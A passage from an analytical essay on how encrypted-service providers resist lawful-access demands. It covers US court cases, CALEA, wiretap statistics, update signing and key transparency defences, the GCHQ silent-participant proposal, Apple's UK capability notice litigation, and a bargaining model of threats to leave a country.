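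Prosecutors were using the same Act in New York, in a drug case against Jun Feng. His phone was an iPhone 5s running iOS 7, an older operating system that Apple could unlock. Apple had opened such phones under court order at least 70 times and had supplied technical wording for the orders. It therefore could not claim that it had no access to the data or no tool to extract it, so the case depended on whether Apple had a legal duty to help.

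Magistrate Judge James Orenstein held in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016) that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order the government wanted. He had invited Apple to argue the point before he decided whether to sign. He accepted that the order would aid the court's jurisdiction and was "necessary or appropriate", but not that it was agreeable to the principles of law. The government argued that any order met this last test unless Congress had prohibited it. Orenstein imagined a president who asks Congress for exactly this power and loses by a unanimous vote. On the government's reading, a court could grant the power the next day, because Congress had rejected a bill but not passed a ban. He thought that absurd, and probably unconstitutional, because it would let judges give the executive a power that legislators had refused.

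Even if the Act did apply, Orenstein would have refused, on the three factors that the Supreme Court had used in the telephone case.

One factor was how close the company was to the crime. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple still owns the software it licenses to customers. Orenstein replied that Feng's crime was selling methamphetamine, not software.

Another was the burden on the company. The telephone company was a regulated utility that used pen registers itself, whereas Apple promoted the security of its products to customers and did not want to weaken it. He asked whether the Act would also let a court force a drug maker to supply chemicals for executions despite its moral objections. The government said only that it would depend on the facts.

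The last factor was necessity. In another case in the same district, prosecutors had told a judge that the government had a tool to get past iPhone passcodes, but they now said that the tool might destroy Feng's data. Orenstein concluded that they had contradicted themselves too often to prove that they needed Apple's help.

The Justice Department appealed to a district judge, Margo Brodie (Lederman, 2016), but dropped the appeal that April after someone gave investigators the passcode. A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a cancelled order has no force, so neither dispute set a precedent.

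Apple's clearest legal win concerned the phone it could easily have opened, while an outside firm opened the better-protected phone before the legal dispute was over. Orenstein's ruling also records a claim of impossibility that was narrower than it sounded. Apple had told him that it could not get past the passcode on any phone running iOS 8 or later, but four months later the government was proposing a method for iOS 9. Apple's claim covered only the software it then had, and the government's method required Apple to write more.

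### The encryption clause in the 1994 wiretap law

Orenstein's reasoning depended heavily on what Congress had already decided, above all in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). This capability law requires telecommunications carriers, such as telephone companies, to build their networks so that they can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to investigators with a court order.

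The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* exempt a carrier from having to decrypt a customer's communications, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". A carrier that sells end-to-end encrypted calls and keeps no keys therefore does not have to decrypt them for the government. Orenstein read the clause as barring the government from making carriers build a back door into the encryption they offer. When the law was passed, the government had less reason to push for a stronger requirement because it expected its Clipper Chip to deal with encrypted calls.

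This is a real legal protection for technical inability, but people often give it more credit than it deserves. Its limits are as follows:

- It covers carriers. "Information services", which include electronic messaging, fall outside CALEA's duties altogether, and Orenstein thought that Apple easily qualified as one. An app such as Larkpost is probably free to encrypt because CALEA never applied to it, not because the encryption clause protects it.
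- A neighbouring clause states that CALEA "does not authorize" officials to require or prohibit any particular design. It removes one source of authority and leaves open whether officials could find another elsewhere.
- The duties mostly concern communications in transit. Prosecutors in New York argued that CALEA was irrelevant to data stored on a phone. Orenstein disagreed, because he saw the law as part of a wider scheme in which Congress had chosen whom to burden, but he called this part of the case a close call.
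- Congress can amend it. The clause was still in the edition of the Code that the government published in March 2026.

### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

American courts publish an annual count of wiretaps, which gives some idea of how much the no-data claim hinders investigators. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that police encountered encryption in only seven state and six federal wiretaps in 2015, out of more than 4,000 in all. The latest figures, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, are very different.

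| Year | State taps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered | Federal taps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 258 | 220 | 350 | 313 |
| 2025 | 229 | 217 | 296 | 269 |

In 2025, officials encountered encryption in 525 taps and failed to read the messages in 486 of them, or 93%, up from 88% the year before. Judges authorised 1,735 taps in 2025, but prosecutors had sent no data for 329. Encryption at least partly blocked investigators in about 35% of the remaining 1,406.

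Wiretaps that met encryption have fallen by 14% since 2024, but all wiretaps fell by 24%, so the decline does not mean that the problem is easing. The overall fall was largely because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of old cases in 2024.

The figures are rough. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which found that every county prosecutor might read the reporting form differently. A tap that yields unreadable messages may still pick up ordinary calls, so encryption does not always make it useless. But investigators who know that a suspect uses Signal may never apply for a tap, and the count excludes locked phones. On balance, the count probably understates how often encryption hinders investigators.

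Judges had approved all of these wiretaps, most of which concerned drugs. Where the provider had no key, it broke no law by leaving investigators with unreadable text. Congress chose to allow this in 1994 and has not reversed that choice, so the consequences fell entirely on the police.

### What would change the answer

Legislators could remove this defence by requiring companies to be able to decrypt users' data. In 2025 Florida considered a bill that would have made social media companies give police a way to decrypt minors' accounts with a warrant or subpoena. It died in the state's House of Representatives that May. If it had passed and survived a court challenge, a company that said it held no keys would have been admitting that it was breaking Florida law. British technical capability notices can already require companies to maintain such a capability, and Australia and Canada have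 pursued capability orders of their own.

Even Orenstein's ruling, the best result any provider had in these cases, does not protect providers from such a law. He wrote that a legislature is "of course free" to let police conscript private help, and he declined to say whether the government's interest in opening phones should prevail. He objected to judges settling the matter with a statute from 1789.

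Premise 1 therefore needs the condition that inability protects a provider only where the law does not require it to be able to comply. As Signal's replies show, the no-data claim is a complete answer to a demand for existing records. It holds whether or not the demand is lawful, but it does not answer an order to start collecting data. The no-tool claim delays compliance and makes it more expensive, since someone has to write the software, but a provider that employs competent programmers can seldom show that the work is impossible. It then needs the no-duty claim, which depends on law rather than engineering.

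## Control of software updates and secret orders

Signal could answer subpoenas with little more than two timestamps, but it signs its own updates and runs the directory that phones use to look up each contact's key. An official who controlled the updates or the directory could read future messages without breaking the encryption.

### How a signed update reaches a phone

Larkpost, the imaginary messaging company, would release a new version in four steps:

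1. Its programmers write source code, and a computer compiles the code into a file that a phone can run.
2. Larkpost calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the hash with a secret signing key.
3. An app store or Larkpost's own server sends the file and the signature to the phone.
4. The phone, which already holds the matching public key, recalculates the hash and installs the file only if the signature fits.

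The signature confirms that someone with the signing key approved this file. The phone cannot check whether the file matches the source code Larkpost has published, or whether anyone else received the same file.

Computer scientist Bryan Ford called automatic updates a ready-made back door in Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, written during the dispute over the San Bernardino phone. A government could demand a copy of a vendor's signing key, as the US government demanded Lavabit's keys. Careful vendors keep signing keys in hardware modules that resist copying, but a government could instead order the vendor to sign a file of its choosing and keep quiet about it. Publishing the source code does not remove the risk, because very few users compile their own copy.

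Notes on a meeting between Snowden and a group of cryptographers, published on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suggest that US agencies probably stole keys more often than they compelled companies to hand them over. Measures that expose a secretly signed version therefore work against stolen keys as well as court orders, which gives vendors a commercial reason to adopt them.

### How a key directory introduces two users

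When Ana installs Larkpost, her phone sends her number and its public key to Larkpost's directory. When Ben enters her number, his phone asks the directory for her key and encrypts his message with whatever key it returns. If the directory returns a stranger's key, the encryption still works, but the stranger can read the message, encrypt it again with Ana's real key and pass it on without Ana or Ben noticing.

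Signal and WhatsApp have long let users check each other's keys manually. Each app derives a long number from both users' keys, and the two people compare it in person or over another channel. This works, but few people do it. Someone who uses several devices also has several keys, and gets a new one whenever she replaces a device.

While Parliament was considering the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act, a post on the same Cambridge blog warned that the Home Secretary could order Apple to quietly add her own public key to a user's keyring in the directory, which would let her listen to that user's video calls.

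### The 2018 proposal for a silent participant

Two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, later proposed something very similar in public. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, noted that many early digital telephone exchanges used their conference-call function for wiretaps. A messaging provider could likewise add a police participant to a chat, which would still be end-to-end encrypted but with "an extra 'end'". The app would also have to suppress the notice that normally tells users someone has joined.

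They argued that because the provider already decides who is who, the police would be borrowing an existing power. They wanted a person at the provider to take part in every request, which would limit the scale of use. They rejected a global key held by governments as "catastrophically dumb". They also doubted that police hacking could replace access through providers, because hacking requires agencies to stockpile software flaws that criminals may find too. They set out six principles, including that access should not change the trust between a provider and its users, and that transparency is essential. *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office* confirmed that the British government uses the six principles in its dealings with industry.

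Schneier on Security's *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal* (2019) is sceptical of exceptional access but calls the GCHQ article a positive contribution for its detail, since officials usually tell companies to find a solution without offering one.

The objections concerned the hiding more than the listening. Landau (2018), in *Exceptional Access*, pointed out that a wiretap on an ordinary telephone line breaks no promise, whereas a provider of end-to-end encryption has undertaken to keep silent listeners out. She also thought that the negotiation of keys would become more complex, and so more prone to error. A coalition of civil society groups, researchers and companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, replied in the *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). It endorsed the six principles and argued that the proposal broke the ones about trust and transparency. It made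 three practical points:

- The code that hides a participant would be in every user's app, so a mistake in it would expose everybody.
- Once the function existed, other governments would demand to use it.
- Frightened users might turn off updates and leave known flaws unrepaired. A working group under President Obama had given loss of trust as its main reason for not pursuing access through updates.

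There is some evidence that people might leave a messaging service they no longer trust. In 2017 the *Guardian* wrongly reported a back door in WhatsApp, and Landau recounts that some journalists and human rights workers considered moving to less secure services. Experts could correct the story quickly because WhatsApp had published its design. If the app did contain a hidden listener, nobody could honestly reassure those users. The evidence does not show how many people would leave. Levy and Robinson expected that criminals would not simply move elsewhere, while the coalition expected that they would. Neither offered figures.

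The objection that the altered code would reach everyone does not always hold, because Larkpost could send it to Ana and Ben alone. Any mistake in the code would then affect only their two phones, but the release would have to be secret, and several newer defences make such a release harder to hide.

### Reproducible builds and public release logs

A build is reproducible if two people who compile the same source code with the same tools get exactly the same file. An outsider can then compile Larkpost's published code and compare the result with the file in the app store. A match shows that the file came from that code, but not that the code is harmless, and it covers only the copy that the outsider compared.

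Signal announced in *Reproducible Signal builds for Android* (moxie0, 2016) that anyone could check its Android app this way. Keeping the comparison exact takes continuing work. A monthly report from a project that promotes the method quoted a participant in a discussion of the app who reluctantly concluded that the comparison script would need "a more nuanced look" at the differences (Reproducible Builds, 2025). Someone could hide a change in any difference that a script is set to ignore. The project also runs a server that automatically rebuilds the packages of the Debian operating system, so that checking them does not depend on a volunteer remembering to do it (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

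A public release log helps users check whether they received the same file as everyone else. It lists the hash of every released version, and the vendor can add entries but nobody can remove them. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announced such a log for its Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and for parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google already logged the system images of its Pixel phones. Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because a stolen key or a coerced employee can produce a valid signature on a file that the company never meant to release.

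If Google signed a special version for one user, the file would either be missing from the log, which the user could discover, or be in the log, where anyone could ask why hardly anybody had received it. Log entries are permanent. According to Google's *Errata*, even a test package that Google logged by mistake in December 2025 will stay there.

Google's log does not cover other companies' apps, and it helps only if someone checks it. Google has published tools for checking, but few phone owners will ever run them. With Sigsum, a free logging system, the software that receives a file does the check itself and rejects any signature that has not been logged (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). This is much stronger protection for ordinary users because it requires nothing of them.

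### Key transparency

Key transparency applies a public log to the key directory. WhatsApp introduced it in 2023, Facebook Messenger in November 2025 and Signal in August 2026. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes Signal's version, which works roughly like this:

1. Whenever a user registers or changes number, Signal adds an entry to the log. The entry conceals the phone number and key from anyone reading the log.
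2. Outside auditors check that each change added one entry and altered no earlier one. They then sign the result, and they sign only one version of each, so Signal cannot show Ana one log and Ben another.
3. Ana's phone regularly looks up her own entry and checks that the key is hers.
4. Ben's phone looks up Ana's entry when he asks it to, and does so again later, in case someone inserted a false key and then put the real one back.

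The auditors do not know which key is really Ana's, so they would sign a false entry that followed the rules. Only her phone can detect that the entry is false, but it cannot confirm on its own that Ben sees the same log. The scheme therefore needs both checks. An efficient search makes them practical, since a phone has to examine only about 30 entries in a log of a billion.

Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a new batch of hundreds of thousands of keys about every two minutes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits the logs for WhatsApp and Messenger. Signal's app requires recent signatures from three auditors: Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a malicious server could show different users different logs for at most a week before their phones began to display warnings.

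Police searching for a kidnapped child might accept discovery after a week, but an agency that hoped to watch a dissident for years would not. The warning that automatic verification is "currently unavailable" is also vague, because it can appear for innocent reasons.

Key transparency only partly protects against the GCHQ proposal. If Larkpost secretly attached a police device to Ana's account, her phone would find a key that was not hers. But if Larkpost added a separate police account to a group chat, that account's key would be genuine, and the members would have to rely on the app to list everyone in the chat.

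### Witness cosigning

Most logs work only if the phone can reach the internet to check them. An investigator who has seized a phone can keep it offline, and a hostile network operator can block access to the log. Altered software can also switch off the check as soon as it starts running.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta et al., 2015) proposes that devices refuse any update that lacks signatures from a large group of independent witnesses. Before anyone can install a release, the vendor sends it to the witnesses, who record it, run whatever checks they can, and sign it. The signatures come with the update, so a device can check them without a connection.

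A phone should not have to check signatures from thousands of witnesses, so the CoSi protocol arranges the witnesses in a tree and merges their signatures into one of about 100 bytes. In a test with a simulated delay of 200 milliseconds between machines, 8,192 witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The test ran on at most 32 physical computers, so it showed that the method scales but not that thousands of organisations would volunteer.

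Witnesses would usually not recognise a back door. In Ford's example, Apple receives an order to sign a doctored copy of iOS 11.2.1. The witnesses would still see two different files with the same version number and could raise the alarm. If Apple labelled the doctored copy 11.2.1.1, the witnesses would see a signed version that almost no customer had received.

What has been deployed is well behind what the paper describes. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians, all operated by a single team, TrustFabric. The devices check that logs add entries without rewriting old ones, but others have to inspect the contents.

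### The odds of detection

Requiring every release to be publicly logged makes it more likely that someone will inspect it. Suppose that 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of inspecting a given release. If the release is logged, the chance that at least one of them inspects it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If it is unlogged and sent to only one of them, the chance is 1%.

People who inspect an update may still miss a well-hidden flaw. If only one inspector in five would recognise it, each person's chance of finding it, including Ana's, drops to 0.2%, and the group's drops to 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. This calculation also assumes that the 500 people act separately. If they all wait for the same laboratory to publish its analysis, their combined chance is little better than one checker's.

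The defences also catch different things, as four orders to Larkpost illustrate.

| What the state orders | Key transparency | Public release log | Reproducible builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false key for Ana in the directory | Ana's phone finds a key that is not hers | No help | No help |
| A police account in a group chat, which the app hides | No help, because the account's key is genuine | Shows that the altered app exists | Reveal a mismatch, unless Larkpost publishes the hiding code |
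| An altered app for Ana alone | No help, because the altered app can fake the check | Her copy is missing or stands out | Reveal a mismatch only if someone compares her copy |
| A weakened app for everyone, under a public law | May raise no alarm | Lists it like any other release | Match, if Larkpost publishes the weakened code |

### Makers at three levels of the phone

Every defence in the table protects Larkpost's app and directory, but the app runs on software that other companies write. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (Klauser, Albert et al., 2026), by a German team of lawyers, computer scientists and a sociologist, examines which of these companies a legislature could sensibly oblige to help with interception. With a court order, German police may already break into a suspect's device to read messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. The law requires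 telephone companies to help with ordinary wiretaps, but it does not require app or phone makers to help with encrypted messages.

| Level | Who would have to help | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | WhatsApp, Signal, Threema, Telegram and many others | The interception can be limited to relevant messages in one app | Many companies to oblige, and deeper software could tamper with the evidence |
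| Operating system | Mainly Google and Apple | Few companies, and access to every app | Exposes almost everything on the phone, which invites abuse |
| Firmware, the device's lowest layer of software | Device makers such as Samsung and Apple | Outsiders cannot easily tamper with the evidence | Extracting one app's messages is most complicated here |

The operating system is the most troubling case for users. Even if Signal published flawless code, made every build reproducible and logged every key, an order to Google or Apple would still expose the messages on the screen. Release logs for the operating system therefore matter at least as much as logs for the messenger, but so far they cover only some phones.

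Klauser and colleagues think that requiring companies to help with interception could restrain the state, because police who depend on a company cannot intercept on their own. They compare this with telephone companies, which have no general right to review whether a wiretap is lawful but would probably notice gross abuse. Noticing abuse is a weak check, however, if the company must comply and may not speak about it. Klauser and colleagues also consider the idea politically hopeless without a larger international coalition.

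### Gag orders and warrant canaries

A gag order, like the one that came with Signal's first published subpoena, forbids the recipient of a demand from revealing it. British technical capability notices impose the same secrecy, and in its letter to GCHQ the coalition warned that this secrecy would worsen the damage to users' trust.

Some providers try to get around gag orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret order. Suppose Larkpost states on the first of every month that nobody has ever secretly ordered it to alter its app. If such an order arrives in May, Larkpost omits the June statement, and attentive readers can infer why. The canary depends on a legal distinction: a court that can forbid Larkpost to speak may have less power to make it publish a lie. The canary gives no protection where judges treat the missing statement as a disclosure or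 can compel a false one.

A warrant canary, a company's published statement that it has received no secret orders, is a crude signal. It may disappear because an employee forgot to renew it or a new lawyer disliked it. The company can also withdraw it only once, so readers would not learn of a second order. A large company that routinely receives secret demands could never truthfully publish a broad statement. The removal of a narrower one, such as a statement that the company has received no order to sign a special version of its software, would tell readers more.

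Independent witnesses and auditors are harder to silence. A gag on Larkpost does not bind a university in another country that has noticed an odd version number. An auditor can also alert users without publishing anything, because its refusal to sign triggers a warning on their phones. To keep the secret, the state must also gag or coerce enough of these parties. Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) accepts that a powerful state could try this with thousands of witnesses, but predicts that the attempt would eventually leak.

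Exposure still accomplishes nothing unless someone is free to publish the finding without going to prison, and someone can act on it, such as by challenging the order in court, questioning a minister or moving to another service. Where researchers risk prosecution and courts defer to the police, a log entry can prove interference but does nothing to stop it. Premise 4 of the argument, that law and politics can deter coercion, applies directly to this technical defence, because the log makes secret interference visible and the legal freedom to respond gives the state a reason to avoid it.

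### An order that nobody hides

A state with a statute behind it can also order a weakened update openly. Boing Boing reports that Ford himself concedes cosigning cannot prevent a government from forcing Apple to put a back door in every iOS device. Larkpost could log the weakened version, the witnesses could sign it, and outsiders could reproduce it exactly from the published code, so every check would pass without anyone concealing anything.

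This openness would alert criminals to the change on the same day as everyone else. It would also give millions of customers a reason to object, whereas a secret change could target one suspect who knew nothing about it. But the customers' objections would be political, because signatures and logs do not give users a veto. Larkpost would have to ship the weakened version, fight the order or stop offering the service in that country.

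## Withdrawing a protected feature or leaving the country

In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its strongest encryption for iCloud storage, to new customers in the United Kingdom. The British government had secretly ordered the company to keep its customers' stored data readable. Apple also challenged the order in court.

A provider can withdraw a feature or its whole service from a country instead of complying there. Apple withdrew one feature, and several messaging companies have threatened to withdraw their services entirely. Whether such threats protect anyone depends on how much leaving would harm the company and the government.

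### Which keys Apple holds

Apple sorts iCloud data into categories and lists who holds the keys to each. Fifteen categories are end-to-end encrypted for everybody, and Advanced Data Protection raises the number to 25.

| Data | Keys under the default setting | Keys under Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords, health data, payment details and 12 other categories | User's devices | User's devices |
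| Device backups, iCloud Drive files, photos, notes, reminders, Safari bookmarks, shortcuts, voice memos, Wallet passes, Freeform boards | Apple | User's devices |
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |
| Dates, sizes and checksums (fingerprints) of stored files | Apple | Apple |

New British customers lost the protection in the second row. Apple stresses in its notice to them that iMessage remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain. This is true of messages in transit, but a backup under the default setting can still give Apple a copy of the message key. British customers can avoid this by turning off iCloud Backup, though few are likely to know that. Once it is off, the phone creates a new key for future messages and stores it only on the device.

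Apple could not switch the feature off for the British customers who already had it, because a customer's device has to upload the keys first. It told them they would have a period of time to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple had still set no deadline in November 2026. People who had enabled the feature in time have therefore kept it for at least 21 months, while later buyers of the same phone cannot have it.

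### What a technical capability notice can require

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary may give a company a technical capability notice if she considers it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, approves it. The notice can go to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice does not authorise anyone to read anything. Investigators still need a warrant or other authorisation for the data, and the notice ensures that the company can carry it out.

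*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the duties that a notice may impose. For interception warrants they include:

- handing over what the warrant covers within one working day;
- being able to intercept up to 1 in 10,000 of the company's British customers at the same time;
- being able to remove encryption that the company applied, or that someone applied on its behalf, "where reasonably practicable";
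- telling the Home Secretary about planned changes and new services.

For a service with 20 million British customers, the second duty covers only 2,000 people at once, but the company must be able to include any customer.

Apple could claim inability under the words "where reasonably practicable" because it cannot decrypt what customers have stored under Advanced Data Protection. However, a device already uploads its keys to Apple when a customer turns the setting off, so Apple would mainly have to trigger this upload without the customer's consent. An engineer would find it hard to call that impracticable, so Apple would do better to argue that no law should require it.

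Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost before giving it a notice. The company must then obey and keep the notice secret, and the government can ask a court to enforce both duties. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it.

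A company can ask the Home Secretary to review a notice, and can then complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act in 2024 to stop the company from making changes during a review that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. It can still remove an encrypted feature, but it cannot launch a new one.

### American pressure and a second notice

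On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice in January demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. The newspaper said the demand had no known precedent in major democracies. It predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain, but that this would not satisfy the demand, which also covered users in other countries. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain later that month.

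American politicians objected at once. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the tribunal's first public ruling on the case, quotes several of them. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that access to Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. After meeting the British Prime Minister, President Trump said "We told them you can't do this" and compared the demand to something one hears about with China.

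The Home Office tried to keep Apple's lawsuit secret and asked the tribunal not to list the hearing. The judges replied that a hearing entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step", and published the date and case number without the names. On 7 April 2025 they refused to hide who the parties were and what the case was about. In July, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, so that lawyers could argue in public about a notice whose existence nobody had confirmed. The tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to join the case.

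The British government then seems to have yielded to Washington. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted an official in the UK's technology department as saying that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. But on 1 October the same newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, aimed at British users, and that the American administration was no longer pressing for its withdrawal. Privacy International points out that the public does not know whether a "British user" is a citizen, a resident or anyone in the country.

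A few days later, the tribunal dismissed Apple's lawsuit with both sides' agreement because of a "change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Bernard Keenan suggested in the article that Apple might have thought it would lose a challenge to an order limited to Britain. Apple nevertheless brought a second claim in July 2026, and by 4 August the tribunal had notified Liberty and Privacy International, which were pursuing their own case against the notices.

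### The judgment of November 2026

The Home Secretary still refused to confirm or deny that Apple had received a notice, arguing that confirmation would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this argument and itself confirmed that Apple had received one. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) examined the public statements one by one, including a report in *The Times* that Home Office sources had confirmed the order.

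The government offered little evidence. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) notes that officials said they had investigated the press reports and found no government source, but gave no details. They also provided no assessment showing that the tribunal's April 2025 disclosures had caused harm. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings to journalists.

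In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) published, Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

Keenan and Basri write that no court or tribunal had ever confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The judges did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties are working towards a full hearing in the first half of 2027, part of it in private. Apple will argue that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires.

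### The government's case

Responding to the ruling, a government spokesperson argued that judges can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The spokesperson said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. Apple has helped the police for years, according to the spokesperson, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

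This is a serious argument. Under the default setting, Apple can still answer warrants for photos and backups. Apple, a private company, chose to offer an option that ends this, and British voters had no say. Parliament debated the Act in public and passed it, and a notice needs a judge's approval. If a child abuser's photo library is the main evidence against him, whether a court sees it depends on which setting he uses.

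The word "maintain" is less accurate for customers who had turned the feature on, since Apple held no keys to most of their data and would have to get them back. The comparison with a car also fits a warrant better than a notice, because searching one car does not affect the others, while a notice changes how Apple stores the data of people whom no one suspects. That does not make the notice wrong, but the government has to justify its effect on those people too, and it cannot do so in public while the notice's contents are secret.

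### No broken encryption

British users lost the protection because it depended on Apple's decision about which settings appear on phones in each country, and the state could put pressure on that decision. Nobody broke any encryption, and nothing in the public record contradicts Apple's statement that it has never built a back door or master key. The protection was brittle in that it held fully against thieves and warrants until February 2025, then disappeared for every new British customer at once.

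Martin thinks that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. Computer Weekly says Apple withdrew it instead of complying. Both descriptions can be right for different notices. If the January notice covered the whole world, withdrawing the feature in Britain left most of it unmet. If the September notice covers only British users, the withdrawal already gives the government almost everything it asked for, except the data of people who enabled the feature before February 2025. The second lawsuit may be partly about those accounts, or Apple may want to offer the feature in Britain again. The public record does not show which.

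The affair also supports premise 4, that politics can make coercion more damaging for the government that uses it. American officials could impose diplomatic consequences on Britain, which British customers could not. But the officials were protecting their own citizens, and they stopped pressing Britain once the order no longer seemed to reach Americans. British customers were no better off than before.

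### When a threat to leave is credible

A company that threatens to leave has to make the government believe it, and the government has to mind. These depend on different things.

A company that leaves a country loses that market. Complying may cost it customers in every other market, because they no longer trust the product or because other governments demand the same access. If the country brings in a share *s* of the company's revenue, and complying would drive away a fraction *f* of the rest, then leaving costs *s* and complying costs *f*(1 − *s*). Leaving is cheaper when *s* is less than *f*/(1 + *f*).

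In this invented example, Larkpost, the imaginary messaging company, earns £100 million a year, including £2 million from a country called Norland. Norland orders it to make messages readable. Larkpost expects that complying would cost it 5% of its business elsewhere, or £4.9 million, so it would rather leave. If Norland brought in £20 million of the £100 million, complying would cost £4 million and leaving £20 million, so a threat to leave would be a bluff. Leaving costs less than complying only if Norland provides less than about 4.8% of Larkpost's revenue.

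Norland's government has its own accounts, again invented and in millions of pounds a year:

| Outcome | Larkpost | Norland's government |
|---|---|---|
| Norland drops the order | 0 | 0 |
| Larkpost complies | −4.9 | +10 |
| Larkpost leaves | −2 | −30 |

The £30 million stands for angry voters, disrupted businesses and the account records that the police would no longer get. If the government thinks that Larkpost will leave with probability *p*, enforcing the order is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* million pounds. This is positive only when *p* is below 25%, so the threat can work even if the government thinks Larkpost will probably stay. But if hardly anyone in Norland uses Larkpost and its departure would cost only £1 million, the government should enforce the order unless it is more than 91% sure that Larkpost will leave.

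A company that threatens to leave a country has the most influence when it can easily do without that country but the country relies heavily on it. A small foundation may be sincere about leaving and still have no influence, and some governments would be pleased to see it go. When Google stopped running its censored search engine in mainland China in 2010, the government kept its censorship rules and Chinese search firms kept the market.

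A company that sells encrypted storage has a cheaper option than leaving the country. Suppose Larkpost also sold encrypted backups and could turn off the encryption for Norland's customers alone. That might cost it £1 million, since nobody abroad would be affected, and give Norland access worth £8 million. Larkpost would choose this over leaving, and Norland would welcome it. Threatening to withdraw only the protection puts little pressure on a government, because the withdrawal gives it most of what it wanted. Apple withdrew a protection in this way and did not leave the country.

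Messaging companies cannot easily withdraw a protection in only one country. If Ana lives in Norland and Ben does not, making Ana's messages readable exposes Ben's side of their conversation too. A messaging company therefore has to choose between weakening the service for people abroad and leaving the country, which makes its threat to leave more serious and more credible.

A threat to withdraw a feature or leave a country is weaker when the company is under a secret order, because it cannot ask the public to complain to ministers. Apple's 2025 notice to customers, for example, did not explain why they were losing a feature. Most known threats to leave concern bills, partly because companies can argue openly about a bill and legislators can change it without admitting defeat in a lawsuit.

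The model leaves out a good deal. For example, ministers may prefer a damaging fight to looking weak, and a company that has threatened to leave and then stayed will find it harder to persuade the next government.

### WhatsApp and Signal in Britain, 2023

The Online Safety Bill would let Ofcom, the British communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. No one knew how to do this in an end-to-end encrypted chat without inspecting messages on the user's phone. In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, told the BBC that Signal would leave the country rather than undermine its users' trust. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said it would not lower its security for Britain either, and noted that 98% of its users lived elsewhere.

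By his figure, WhatsApp would be better off leaving the UK if complying drove away just over 2% of its users abroad. Measured in revenue, the threshold is higher, because British users are probably worth more than average to Meta, but the threat to leave is still believable. The government also had a lot to lose, since WhatsApp is part of daily life for most British adults, so on paper the company had a strong bargaining position.

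In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where this was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some campaigners treated this as a retreat, but ministers denied that the policy had changed. Parliament passed the power into law the following month, and neither company left.

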